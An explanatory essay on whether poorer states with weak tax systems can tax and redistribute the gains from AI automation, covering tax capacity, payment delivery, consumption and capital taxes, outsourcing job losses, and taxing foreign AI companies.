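# Can states with weak tax systems redistribute the gains from AI automation?

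## The question and the five conditions it depends on

A government redistributes income when it takes money from some people, mostly through taxes, and passes it on to others, mostly as payments or public services. Economists, politicians and technology companies are now arguing about how much redistribution the world will need as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more paid work, since automation tends to shift income from workers to the owners of companies. Most of them have in mind a government that knows roughly what its residents earn, can tax the profits from automation and can send money to any household. Many poorer countries have no such government. Their people might still share in the gains from AI, but only if several separate conditions are met.

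India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, according to Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's business there (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). OpenAI counted more than 100 million of them in February. Singh said the audience had doubled since January, but he gave no new total and did not say how many users pay. India's tax department had received a record 78 million income tax returns by the end of August, including those from firms and trusts (Malik, *ITR filing for AY27 touches record 7.8 cr*, 2026). The country has more than 1.4 billion people. Even if every return came from a different worker, most workers would have filed none. If all Indians were to get a share of what AI companies earn in their country, who would hand over the money, and how would the government know whom to pay?

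### Where the gains arise

In a hypothetical case, an American retailer pays a call centre in Manila $10 million a year to answer its phones, and most of that goes on wages. The retailer then replaces the call centre with an AI service that does the same work for $2 million, saving $8 million a year. It may keep the saving as profit, which makes its shareholders richer as soon as the market expects the profit and bids up the shares. If rival retailers have done the same thing, competition may force it to cut prices instead, and its customers gain. The AI company receives $2 million and passes some of it on to cloud providers and chipmakers. All of these gains arise outside the Philippines, which loses the wages and the taxes on both those wages and whatever the staff bought with them.

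The result is quite different when a Philippine bank automates its own call centre. The extra profit goes to the bank's owners, many of whom may live in the country, and Filipino customers may pay lower fees. Only the $2 million subscription leaves the country. So a poor country can have its own gains from automation, and their size depends on who owns the companies that automate and where their customers live. The German research institute GIGA (2026) estimates that outsourced business services make up around 7.4 percent of the gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) of the Philippines, so the example of the American retailer is a practical concern there.

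*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) puts the same point into a formal model. In the model, ζ_K and ζ_AI are the shares of capital income and AI income that go to someone other than the country's own people. In an economy behind the technological frontier, part of both kinds of income may flow abroad. A rise in either share can reduce inequality among residents, but it also lowers their total income. A fall in measured inequality could therefore be bad news, because income that would have gone to rich residents, and that the government might have taxed, has gone elsewhere.

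Much of the gain from AI automation would go to very few places. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) notes that a handful of rich countries hold most of the advanced chips, that nearly all the leading model companies are American or Chinese, and that other countries have to rent access. *The Missing Institution* (Yelizarova) gives a rough sense of scale, citing an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, with $1.7 trillion, or about 11 percent, reaching the Global South outside China. The estimate predates today's models, so the split is more useful than the totals.

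How much redistribution workers would need also depends on where the growth occurs. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, points out that total labour income is GDP multiplied by labour's share of it, so a smaller share of a much larger economy can be more money. In his example, output per person would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and workers get 60 percent of output. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, output after ten years is about 34 percent larger than it would have been, and labour's share can drop to about 45 percent without leaving workers as a group worse off. This is a good argument if the growth and the falling share occur in the same economy. If the growth happens abroad and the home economy still grows by 2 percent, the same drop in labour's share leaves total wages a quarter lower than they would have been without AI.

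Labour's share may not drop that far in poorer countries, at least not soon. Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, reports the World Bank's finding that generative AI puts 14.2 percent of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income ones, and that it could raise productivity in more than 16 percent of jobs in developing economies. Farming and face-to-face services are hard to automate with generative AI. For most poor countries, a sudden rise in unemployment therefore looks less likely than a gradual fall further behind the countries where the profits collect. Countries that export office work are the obvious exception.

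Some gains from AI reach people without any government action, as when somebody in Nairobi gets useful medical advice from a free chatbot. Klinova, who heads AI work at a United Nations innovation lab, counts cheaper goods and the spread of new technology among the main ways poorer countries might benefit. But she also points out that smartphones have become cheap enough to be common in villages that are still poor, where the houses have dirt floors and no sanitation. A government also cannot take the value of free medical advice from one person and give it to another as cash, because it needs a claim on somebody's money to do that.

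### Collecting money and paying it out

The usual measure of a state's tax collection is its tax-to-GDP ratio, which is tax revenue as a share of yearly output. The International Monetary Fund regards 15 percent as a tipping point for funding essential services, and 71 governments are below it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026). The ratio covers only what a state collected in a given year. How much it could keep collecting depends on its tax capacity, which is its lasting ability to assess and collect taxes, as distinct from the rates written in its laws. For example, a parliament can quickly pass a 30 percent income tax, but collecting it from a street vendor who keeps no books is much harder.

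The vendor belongs to the informal sector, meaning work and trade that leave no record the tax authority can use. GIGA reports that nearly 58 percent of the world's workers had informal jobs in 2024, and that the figure is close to 90 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries. These statistics use a somewhat different definition, based on contracts and social protection. They include drivers for ride-hailing apps, who are paid digitally and sometimes have tax numbers, so the share of workers whose income leaves no usable trace is probably a bit lower, though still very large. One small consolation for a government in this position is that it never raised much from taxes on wages, so it has less of that revenue to lose to automation.

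Delivery capacity is a state's ability to identify people, enrol them and get money to them. It requires different information from tax capacity, though people often group the two under "weak institutions". To tax incomes, a state has to find out how much each person earned, and most of the people who know would rather not disclose it. To pay everyone the same amount, it has to know that each person exists, whether it has already paid them, and where to send the money, and few people withhold this information when they stand to be paid.

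A state can be bad at collecting taxes but good at paying people. India is arguably an example, since it receives a modest number of tax returns but has one of the world's largest digital payment networks. The reverse also happens. A government that relies on customs duties and taxes on a few mining companies can collect fairly well with a competent office near the port, yet know very little about who lives in inland villages.

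The two are not fully separate. To pay only the poor, a government has to identify them, which requires much the same information about incomes that its tax office lacks. Statistics on benefits can also make the two hard to distinguish. According to GIGA, fewer than 8 percent of unemployed workers in sub-Saharan Africa receive unemployment benefits. That might be because governments there have no money for benefits or because they cannot tell who is unemployed, and these problems need different remedies.

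### The argument in five premises

Someone who thinks that a state with a weak tax system can redistribute the gains from AI has to believe something like this:

1. The state has a legal claim on part of the gains, or someone who holds them sends it money.
2. Where it has a claim, it can collect.
3. It can choose who should receive the money and make a list of them.
4. It can pay the people on the list.
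5. The payments last and keep their value.

If all five conditions hold, the state can redistribute the gains from AI automation. But each condition can fail on its own, and the failures look different in practice.

Even an excellent tax office can't collect tax on profits if the state has no legal claim to them. Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Bangladesh, where Facebook has about 65 million users but no office. In such a case, the company owes no tax on the profit, so it hasn't evaded any.

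A state can also fail to collect tax that it is legally owed. Irwin and colleagues describe how large technology companies can move ownership of their software and patents to affiliates in low-tax countries and book the profits there. Kenya taxed the revenue of foreign digital companies instead of their profit, which allowed it to tax companies with no physical presence in the country. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, these taxes raised about $12 million in a country of more than 50 million people. That is some 20 cents per person, less than it would cost to send each Kenyan a payment. Low tax rates are part of the reason the sum is so small, so weak enforcement does not fully explain it.

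If the list of recipients is bad, the treasury has money but it goes to the wrong people. For example, a widow without identity papers is left off, while the village head's cousin is listed twice. Payment can fail even when the list is good, because the nearest place to withdraw cash is a day away by bus or the clerk there keeps a tenth of the money. Both failures can look like success in the government's accounts, since the money did go out.

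The fifth premise can fail years after the other four seem settled. Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that governments answer to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, and that people who only receive payments have little to bargain with when someone proposes cutting those payments. Irwin and colleagues make a similar point about states that depend on oil revenue, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as places where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which count somewhat against the argument because their rulers have spent a good deal of oil money on citizens they hardly tax. Whether payments survive therefore seems to depend on more than who pays the taxes.

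Payments can also continue but become worthless through inflation if the amount is fixed in local currency. Assets are no safer when the people who receive them need cash at once. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and most people, who knew little about markets, sold them cheaply to brokers, as Yelizarova recounts. The program formally shared out state industry among citizens, but it helped to create the oligarchs.

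Partial failures multiply, so a state that collects half of what companies owe it and gets half of that to the right people delivers a quarter of the money it was owed. This does not account for the risk that the programme will end within ten years.

The "or" in the first premise matters because the second premise no longer applies if the money comes from outside, for instance from a fund that AI companies or rich countries pay into. The state then needs no tax capacity for this purpose. Yelizarova proposes something of this kind, a global dividend for individuals that would begin with the poorest communities. But such a scheme depends, as Klinova observes, on the willingness of powerful actors to go on sharing. If they stopped, the receiving country would have no tax claim that it could try to enforce.

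The best-known proposals of 2026 do not address states with weak tax systems. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed, among other ideas, a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. The news site The Decoder found the plan mostly about the United States, although the plan states that solutions must ultimately be global. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) also focuses on the United States, as its title indicates.

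### Pessimists and optimists

Pessimists argue that poor states lack both the tax base and the administrative machinery to redistribute the gains. Yelizarova writes that the countries most exposed to disruption "lack the tax base to cushion job loss". The World Bank's figures make it doubtful that poor countries as a group are the most exposed, but her point about the tax base does not depend on that. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* adds that poor countries have weak safety nets and little room in their budgets. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Technological Advancement but Only for a Privileged Few* makes the most basic objection, which is that a government can at least try to compensate the losers from a technology when the winners live in the same country, but a country that loses as a whole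 through trade has no winners at home to tax.

Optimists reply that the old obstacle to paying poor people was delivering the money, and that technology has largely removed it. Brookings (2023), in a concept note on cash transfers, argued that digital identity checks, digital payments and new uses of AI had made it cheaper and more effective than ever to find people in extreme poverty and send them money directly. If that is right, a government no longer needs staff to hand out cash in every district, and it can build a payment system well before it has an equally capable tax office.

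These two positions conflict less than they seem to. The objection about trade concerns the first premise and the complaint about the tax base mostly the second, while Brookings was writing about the third and fourth. Someone could accept all of these points and conclude that poor states could distribute money from AI if they had any. The main disagreement is over whether they have the systems to deliver it. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development?* lists working delivery systems among the things that many poorer countries still lack, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the old obstacle has gone. It also suggests that AI may improve tax administration, but mainly in countries whose institutions already work well, which are not the ones that have the most trouble collecting taxes.

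## Why some states collect little tax, and what raises it

Low-income countries typically collect taxes worth 10 to 20 percent of GDP, while high-income countries average about 40 percent, according to *Why do developing countries tax so little?* (Besley and Persson, 2014). *Building Tax Capacity for Growth and Development* (Baer, Bellon and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that honest taxpayers in developing countries already face high rates. Governments there struggle more to find out what people earn than to set high enough rates.

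### Why records make tax collectable

Tax offices in rich countries rarely have to take a worker's word for her income, because her employer and her bank report it. Economists call this third-party reporting. It isn't obvious why it works, since an employer and a worker could agree to lie. Suppose a shopkeeper pays his only assistant $1,000 a month but reports $500. If the tax on wages is 20 percent, the lie saves $100 a month, which the two can split without anyone else knowing.

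Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, argue that third-party reporting works only if employers and workers can't always collude like this. In their model, large firms can't, because a company with hundreds of employees needs accurate books to run, and many people see those books. Any one of them can reveal the true figures to the government, on purpose or by accident.

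As a hypothetical example, if each employee who knows about the fraud has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, a firm with five employees who all know has a 95 percent chance of keeping the secret that year, while a firm with 300 has a 5 percent chance. Real firms can show the true books to only a few accountants, so the drop is probably less steep, but a big payroll is still much harder to falsify than a small one.

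Kleven and colleagues then model firms that grow as technology improves. At first, firms are small, evasion is easy and the government can sustain only low tax rates. Later, firms are large enough for third-party reporting to work almost perfectly, and the government can raise as much as it wants to spend.

As firms grow, more people become employees, and the income tax expands to cover them. In *Employment Structure and the Rise of the Modern Tax System*, Jensen (2022) assembled data on 100 countries, with long series for the United States (1870–2010) and Mexico (1960–2010). When a country is poor, employees are concentrated near the top of the income distribution, and the government exempts everyone below a high threshold. As wage jobs spread to people with lower incomes, the government lowers the threshold. Jensen offers further evidence that the spread of wage jobs drives the expansion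 of the tax, rather than both being by-products of growth.

A high threshold can therefore be a sensible choice for a government that can't see most incomes. According to an article in the IMF's magazine F&D (2026), registering every street vendor often achieves little because many earn too little to owe tax.

A shop charges value-added tax (VAT) on its sales and deducts the VAT it has paid to suppliers, so it has a reason to ask each supplier for an invoice. That invoice gives the tax office evidence of the supplier's sale. This incentive is missing at the final sale, because a consumer has nothing to deduct and little reason to ask for a receipt. VAT still raises more than a third of tax revenue in many low- and middle-income countries, F&D reports, although non-compliance costs developing economies about 3 percent of GDP on average.

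In Besley and Persson's account, tax collection depends on government as well as on firm size, so a poor state can do more than wait for its economy to grow. *State Capacity, Institutions and Growth* (Bellon and Warwick, 2025) summarises their view that the ability to tax, a working legal system and the administrative ability to deliver public goods such as health care and roads reinforce one another. For example, courts that enforce contracts help firms grow, and bigger firms leave records that help the state collect the tax that funds the courts. Besley and Persson also attribute low tax collection to a weak sense of national identity and poor norms of compliance, which better bookkeeping would do little to change.

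### How much more poor states could collect

Of the 71 developing countries that collect less than 15 percent of GDP in taxes, 40 are low-income, 38 are rich in natural resources and 23 are fragile or in conflict, and many belong to more than one group. The resource-rich ones have collected only about 8 percent of GDP in taxes since the early 1990s. Baer and colleagues suggest this is partly because these countries' governments also have money from oil, gas and mining that does not count as tax.

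IMF staff also estimate each country's tax gap, the difference between what it collects and the most it could collect. They estimate this maximum by comparing countries, taking into account income per person, economic structure, openness to trade and institutions. For low-income countries, the maximum averages 17.7 percent of GDP, and the gap is about 5 percent of GDP. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, that gap would be $50 per person.

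Baer and colleagues warn that the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model and should not serve as a policy target. Some countries have a tax potential well below 15 percent, so even a perfect tax reform would not get them there. They would have to improve their institutions more generally, and the IMF staff estimate that raising low-income countries' institutions to the standard of emerging economies would add only another 1.2 to 2 percent of GDP in revenue.

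Even countries that succeed in raising more tax do so slowly. *Taxing for Growth*, a World Bank staff paper by Choudhary, Ruch and Skrok (2024), found that countries that raised their tax-to-GDP ratio gained an average of 3 percentage points in ten years. At that pace, a gap of 5 points would take almost 17 years to close, so a government that starts only when AI profits arrive would be starting late.

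The 15 percent benchmark comes from research on a "tipping point", a level of taxation above which economies grow noticeably faster. Gaspar, Jaramillo and Wingender proposed it in 2016, after finding in historical data that growth over the following years jumped once taxes reached 12.75 percent of GDP. Choudhary and colleagues controlled for investment, debt and other influences on growth, and got 12.5 percent.

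Bellon and Warwick repeated the exercise with data from 1965 to 2019 on 150 countries that are not rich in natural resources, and the estimated threshold fell to slightly above 10 percent. Most of the drop occurred because many countries have revised their GDP upward since 2016, which lowered their tax ratios. For example, if a country collects $13 in tax for every $100 of recorded output, and its statisticians then find businesses they had missed and revise output up to $130, the tax ratio falls from 13 to 10 percent even though the country collects the same amount of tax.

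The threshold moves by about a fifth when statisticians revise their figures, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular country should aim for 12 or 14 percent. Baer and colleagues concede that 15 percent "is not based on exact science" and defend it as a practical target with some margin above the estimates.

The evidence that countries grow faster after crossing the threshold has held up better than the estimate of where the threshold lies. Countries that crossed it grew by about 10 percentage points more over the next decade than similar countries that stayed below, and the two groups had been growing at similar rates beforehand. But this average combines two groups that both started with tax ratios of about 8 percent. Baer and colleagues call them "long-haulers", which kept raising their ratios to between 13 and 16 percent within a decade, and "bouncers", which slipped back. After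 ten years, income per person in the long-haulers had grown 16 percent more than in countries that never crossed, while the bouncers had gained almost nothing.

The benefit probably comes from what a government builds with the money. Long-haulers raised public investment and their governments became more effective, but neither happened in bouncers. A single good year might pay for a road but not for the staff to maintain it.

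One weakness of this evidence is that the researchers sorted countries into the two groups by how often their tax ratios stayed above the threshold after crossing it. A country that was booming for other reasons would have found it easier to keep its ratio up, since its firms were growing and hiring, and would have ended up in the group that stayed above the threshold more often. Growth may therefore have been as much a cause of the sustained tax ratios as a result of them. Either way, nothing in these studies suggests that a brief surge in revenue from AI would put a poor country on a path of faster growth.

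### What has raised revenue

Indonesia provides the best evidence that a state can collect far more tax without waiting for its economy to change. In the mid-2000s, its tax authority moved the largest few hundred companies in each of 19 regions from ordinary tax offices to special offices for medium-sized taxpayers. The tax law stayed the same, but the new offices had four to five times as many staff per company.

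*Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* (Basri, Felix and colleagues, 2021) followed the companies through nine years of tax records. The authority had not chosen them at random, and nobody had kept the spreadsheets it used to select them. The researchers therefore compared them with companies in the same region that had stayed in the ordinary offices, weighting the companies that stayed so that their tax payments and revenue in 2005 matched those of the companies that moved. The two groups had followed very similar trends until the move, so the move plausibly caused the difference that appeared afterwards.

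Over the next six years, the companies in the special offices paid 127 percent more tax, after inflation, than they otherwise would have. Corporate income tax rose by 118 percent and VAT by 133 percent. The extra administration cost about 1.5 percent of the extra revenue.

The companies' reported sales, costs and taxable income all rose at roughly the same rate, and they also reported more employees and higher wage bills. This suggests that they had been keeping part of their business off the books and had now begun to declare it. Stricter treatment of deductions would have raised their reported profits relative to their sales. The effect was between 1.5 and 2.5 times as large after six years as after two, although the number of staff had hardly changed.

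One reason may be that ordinary offices had few staff, so they concentrated on their biggest taxpayers. Companies under these offices faced more audits as they grew, which gave them a reason to stay small, or at least to look small. The special offices removed that incentive by treating companies of different sizes more evenly.

Basri and colleagues also calculated that Indonesia would have had to raise the top rate for all companies from 30 to 38 percent to collect the same amount of corporate income tax. They based this on rate changes in 2009 and 2010, which showed that companies report about 0.58 percent less profit when the share of profit they keep after tax falls by 1 percent.

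The study has a possible conflict of interest, since Basri was Indonesia's finance minister in 2013 and 2014, after the reform. I worry more about how well the result generalizes. These companies were already registered and were large enough to have income worth hiding. They made up 4 percent of all firms, and adding staff for the smaller ones would surely bring in less per official. The total gain was at least $4 billion, which is excellent value for a tax office. But it comes to about $17 for each of the roughly 230 million Indonesians at the time, which would be a very small basic income.

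Other programmes have raised less relative to their cost. In 1998 Brazil's development bank began offering municipalities subsidised loans to improve their taxpayer registries and streamline their audits. Basri and colleagues cite a study by Gadenne that found the extra revenue roughly equal to the cost. The two programmes differ in too many ways to say exactly why Indonesia's had a much higher return, but Indonesia did assign its staff to where most of the unpaid tax was likely to be.

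Evidence from much poorer states is thinner. Bellon and Warwick cite randomised experiments by Bergeron and colleagues in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which showed that better administration and better-designed taxes can together raise both tax rates and compliance. A government that can't enforce a tax gains little by raising the rate, because fewer people pay. With better enforcement, a higher rate may bring in more money.

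Many governments now hope that software will do some of this work. F&D recommends electronic filing, real-time invoicing and data analysis. It also calls AI a powerful tool for improving compliance but gives no example of a tax office where AI has raised revenue. Baer and colleagues advise states with little capacity to start with simple systems that let large taxpayers register, file and pay. Their cases include Guinea-Bissau, as an example of digitalisation from scratch.

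AI could help tax offices check companies' VAT records against each other. Indonesian officials were still doing this by hand in 2011, and software could do it for every company in the country overnight. But even a very capable AI system has nothing to compare if neither a vendor nor her customer writes anything down. Somebody also has to follow up the mismatches it finds, so flagging 10,000 suspicious returns adds little in an office with enough auditors for 200. This fits Rethink Priorities' expectation that AI will mostly help tax offices that already work well.

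### Taxing consumption first and capital later

AI may also change which taxes are worth collecting. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what governments should tax if machines become able to do nearly all economically valuable work.

They divide the change into two stages. In the first, labour earns a shrinking share of income, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Their model uses a standard equation for output,

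Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers get the remaining 1 − α, so a tax on wages at rate τ raises τ(1 − α) of output. At a rate of 30 percent, it raises 18 percent of output when α is 0.4 but only 3 percent when α is 0.9. No tax rate can make up for this, because the government can't take more than workers earn.

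Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. In their model, a constant consumption tax at rate τ_C has the same effect as a tax of τ_C/(1 + τ_C) on wages plus a one-off tax at the same rate on existing wealth. With a consumption tax of 25 percent, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax, just as if the government had taken 20 percent of the money first. Shareholders as well as workers pay the tax when they spend. Unlike a tax on the returns to saving, it doesn't distort the choice between spending now and spending later.

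In the second stage, AI systems absorb a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption, so a consumption tax misses much of the economy. Governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. A higher tax gives people more today but leaves less capital to grow for the future. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate is 1 − β, where β measures how much people value consumption next year relative to this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. Under other assumptions about preferences and a high return on capital, it rises to about 11 percent.

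States with weak tax systems could follow some of this advice more easily than other states because they already rely on consumption taxes. VAT raises over a third of revenue in many poorer countries. Trade taxes, which are fairly easy to collect at the border, still raise about a quarter in many developing economies. These governments have much less wage tax revenue to replace than Germany or the United States.

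But Korinek and Lockwood themselves name evasion and administrative cost as limits on the consumption tax, and both are worse in poor countries. If a government raises VAT, a supermarket has to charge the higher rate while the stall outside charges no VAT, so some customers will switch to the stall. Korinek and Lockwood also point out that once labour taxes matter less, it may make sense to set different tax rates for different goods, depending on how easy the taxes are to evade. Weak states already have reason to do this. Excise taxes on fuel and tobacco suit them because the government can collect from a few importers and factories.

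Consumption taxes can fall more lightly on poor families than on richer ones if the poor do more of their shopping at informal stalls that don't charge the tax. These taxes have a reputation for hurting the poor, who spend most of what they earn, and *Informality, Consumption Taxes, and Redistribution* (Bachas, Gadenne and Jensen, 2024) examines whether they do. If a poor family makes 80 percent of its purchases from stalls that charge no VAT, and a richer family makes 20 percent, a 15 percent VAT adds 3 percent to the poor family's spending and 12 percent to the richer family's. The true gap would be smaller, because stallholders pay VAT on some of their own supplies and pass it on in their prices.

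If real shopping follows that pattern, exempting food from VAT mostly helps people who buy it in supermarkets, and the government might do better to tax food and pay out the money. In that case, a tax office that registered the stalls would raise more revenue, but it would do so by taxing poorer people more heavily.

The redistribution in Korinek and Lockwood's model comes from an equal payment to everyone. Suppose one household spends $1,000 a year and another spends $10,000, and each pays a 10 percent tax on top. Together they pay $1,100. If each gets $550 back, the poorer household gains $450 and the richer one loses $450. Without the payment, the poorer household loses $100. A state that can collect VAT but can't pay its residents would therefore have the tax without the redistribution.

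The second stage is out of reach for most poor countries because the chips and the AI companies are in other countries, where their governments can't tax them. The paper also recommends public funds that own stakes in AI companies, but a government would need money to invest before it had any returns to distribute.

Korinek and Lockwood also recommend heavier taxes on things whose supply is fixed, such as land, radio spectrum and deposits of the rare earths used in computing hardware. These taxes may be more useful to poor countries than the paper's more prominent proposals. Every poor country has land to tax, and some have the minerals. Land also can't be moved to a tax haven. Yet F&D reports that most developing economies make little use of property taxes, partly because their property registries are out of date and partly because of political resistance, which is to be expected where landowners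 sit in parliament.

The paper also considers token taxes, which are surcharges on the use of AI models, billed in units called tokens. It favours taxing tokens only when the final user is a consumer, since taxing business use would discourage production. That distinction is easy to enforce if the tax office already knows which customers are registered businesses. Otherwise, many consumers will claim to be businesses to avoid the tax.

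### Whether low taxes on wages protect a poor state

Automation directly threatens the budgets of rich countries. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues explain in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most of these countries tax wages more heavily than profits, so revenue falls when income shifts from wages to profits. Revenue falls further if the profits go abroad, or if the gains reach consumers as lower prices, which are untaxed. In their simulation of an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tax revenue over ten years ranged from roughly flat in the best scenario to 15 percent lower in the worst. Once they included support for displaced workers, the loss reached 28 percent.

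Personal income tax raises relatively little in developing countries, so a poor state should lose less through this channel. This argument is weakest for countries with large outsourcing industries. A call-centre agent in Manila or a programmer at an Indian IT company is the kind of taxpayer that Kleven and colleagues describe, with a large employer, a payroll and a documented wage.

So far the Philippine industry is growing. It employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. Contact centres and related services added about 60,000 of those jobs, bringing their total to 1.68 million. Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) reported the same total in June, citing an industry association. But the industry once aimed for 2.5 million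 workers by 2028, and its best case is now 2.14 million.

Global figures look worse. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest. The decline began in high-income countries, but call-centre employment has also stalled or shrunk in middle-income countries, while other office work there has kept growing.

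Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine numbers cover 2025, while Revelio's run into 2026, and the Philippines may be winning work that other countries lose. AI could help it do so. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI smooths over language differences. The Straits Times cites a study in which an AI assistant made each agent 15 percent more productive. Such a gain also makes a Manila call centre cheaper for its clients. Whether employment then rises depends on how much more service those clients buy.

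That may not last. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) describes automation as starting to replace tasks in both countries. According to Revelio Labs, the head of the outsourcing company TaskUs said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. American politicians are also trying to bring call centres back to the US, so a fall in Philippine employment would not necessarily be caused by AI.

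The Philippine government would lose about $114 million a year in income tax and VAT if a tenth of the 1.9 million jobs disappeared, assuming each job paid $6,000 a year and each worker paid $600 of that in these taxes. If the country produces around $500 billion a year and collects about 15 percent of that in tax, the loss is roughly 0.15 percent of revenue. It would be about 1.5 percent if every job disappeared and nobody found another. These are guesses, and they leave out company taxes and the effect on shops and landlords who depend on the workers' spending, but the direct loss would have to be several times larger to threaten the budget.

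The claim that poor states are safer seems broadly right about their treasuries, but much less so about their people. In the same example, workers lose $1.14 billion in wages, ten times what the government loses, and the government has less money than a rich one to help them. Many would find other work, but it would often be worse. Revelio Labs found that half of the former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved to the technical and customer-success roles where median pay rises.

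AI could also hold back the tax system over the longer term. In Jensen's data, the income tax expands as people move into jobs where an employer reports their earnings, and call centres have been one of the most reliable ways into such jobs in poorer countries. If AI closes that route, people who would have joined a payroll may stay in work that leaves no record. The government would lose no existing revenue, because it never taxed these people, but it would lose one of the main ways its tax collection was likely to improve.

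## Who may tax the profits of foreign AI companies

A government that doesn't know most of its residents' incomes might still hope to tax the AI companies that sell to them, but most of these companies are outside the country. If they were inside it, they would be among the easiest taxpayers to assess, because there are only a handful of them, they keep good books and their customers pay electronically.

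### The physical presence rule

Governments worked out the rules for taxing companies across borders in the 1920s, when a company that did much business in a foreign country usually had a building there. Thousands of treaties between pairs of countries still follow these rules. Under them, a country can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, which means an office, a factory or another fixed place of business. The United Nations' model treaty also counts staff who provide services in the country for at least six months of the year.

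An AI company can serve a whole country without any of these. Its taxes may then go mostly to its home country, as they do for older American technology companies. Human Rights Watch cites an analysis which found that six of these companies earned nearly half of their $11 trillion in revenue outside the United States between 2015 and 2024, but only 30 percent of the taxes they reported went to foreign governments. Tax havens received a disproportionate share of that 30 percent. Google pays over 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*.

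Treaties are less of an obstacle for the poorest countries, because they have signed few of them. *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* (2026), from the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD), reports that treaties cover 76 percent of services imports for lower-middle-income countries but only 11 percent for low-income ones. Where no treaty applies, as between Kenya and the United States, a country's own law decides what it may tax, and its parliament can change that law. The country may still struggle to collect tax from a company that has no staff or property there, and the company's home government may retaliate.

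### Where the money from one subscription goes

Suppose an American AI company sells a subscription to a translator in Nairobi for $20 a month before tax. The company spends $15 of that on computing, staff and research, and makes a profit of $5. It adds Kenya's 16 percent VAT, or $3.20, to the bill and sends it to the Kenya Revenue Authority. It also owes Kenya a 3 percent levy on the $20, or 60 cents, whether or not it makes a profit. The company records its profit in the United States, or wherever it has placed the ownership of its software, and pays any tax on the profit there.

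If the translator lived in Manila, the company would add $2.40, because the Philippines has charged 12 percent VAT on foreign digital services since June 2025. The Philippines does have a tax treaty with the United States, which stops it from taxing the profit unless the company has a permanent establishment in the Philippines.

Kenya's VAT brings in more than a tax on the profit would. Even if Kenya could tax the entire $5 at its normal company rate of 30 percent, it would get only $1.50, and no serious proposal would let the customer's country tax the entire profit. One formula in the UN's model treaty would let Kenya tax 30 percent of the profit, which would raise 45 cents. An OECD plan would share out only a quarter of the profit above a 10 percent margin, which would raise less than 25 cents for Kenya.

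This comparison depends heavily on the company's profit margin. If the company spent all its revenue on chips and research, a tax on profit would raise nothing, while the VAT and the levy would raise as much as before. If it kept $12 of the $20 as profit, a 30 percent tax on all of it would raise $3.60, slightly more than the VAT. So a country that can tax only sales does reasonably well while AI companies have thin margins, but misses out on the most revenue if AI becomes as profitable as investors hope.

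A tax on subscriptions raises nothing from people who use AI for free, because VAT is charged as a percentage of the price. Many of ChatGPT's very large number of users in India may not pay for it. If an AI company earns money by showing them advertisements, a tax on its advertising revenue could collect some of that money.

### Four taxes compared

Most proposals for a country in Kenya's position are versions of four taxes.

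| Tax | What it taxes | Who pays it to the government | What the tax office must know | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT on imported digital services | The price a consumer pays | The foreign seller, or an app store that sells for it | Sales to consumers in the country | Mostly consumers |
| Digital services tax | Revenue from local users, including advertising | The foreign company | Local revenue, even where users pay nothing | Customers and advertisers, partly the company |
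| Profit tax based on economic presence | A real or assumed profit on local sales | The foreign company or its local representative | Local sales, plus the company's profit margin if the law doesn't assume one | The company in principle, customers in part |
| Token tax | AI use by final consumers | The AI company, with a cloud provider checking the amount | How much AI each customer used, which model, and whether the customer is a business | Mostly users |

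In each case the tax office relies on information from abroad. When a Kenyan business buys an AI service, the government can at least order the business to withhold part of the payment and send it to the tax office. It can't expect consumers to do the same, so it depends on the seller, or on a bank or card company that handles the payment, to collect the tax on their purchases.

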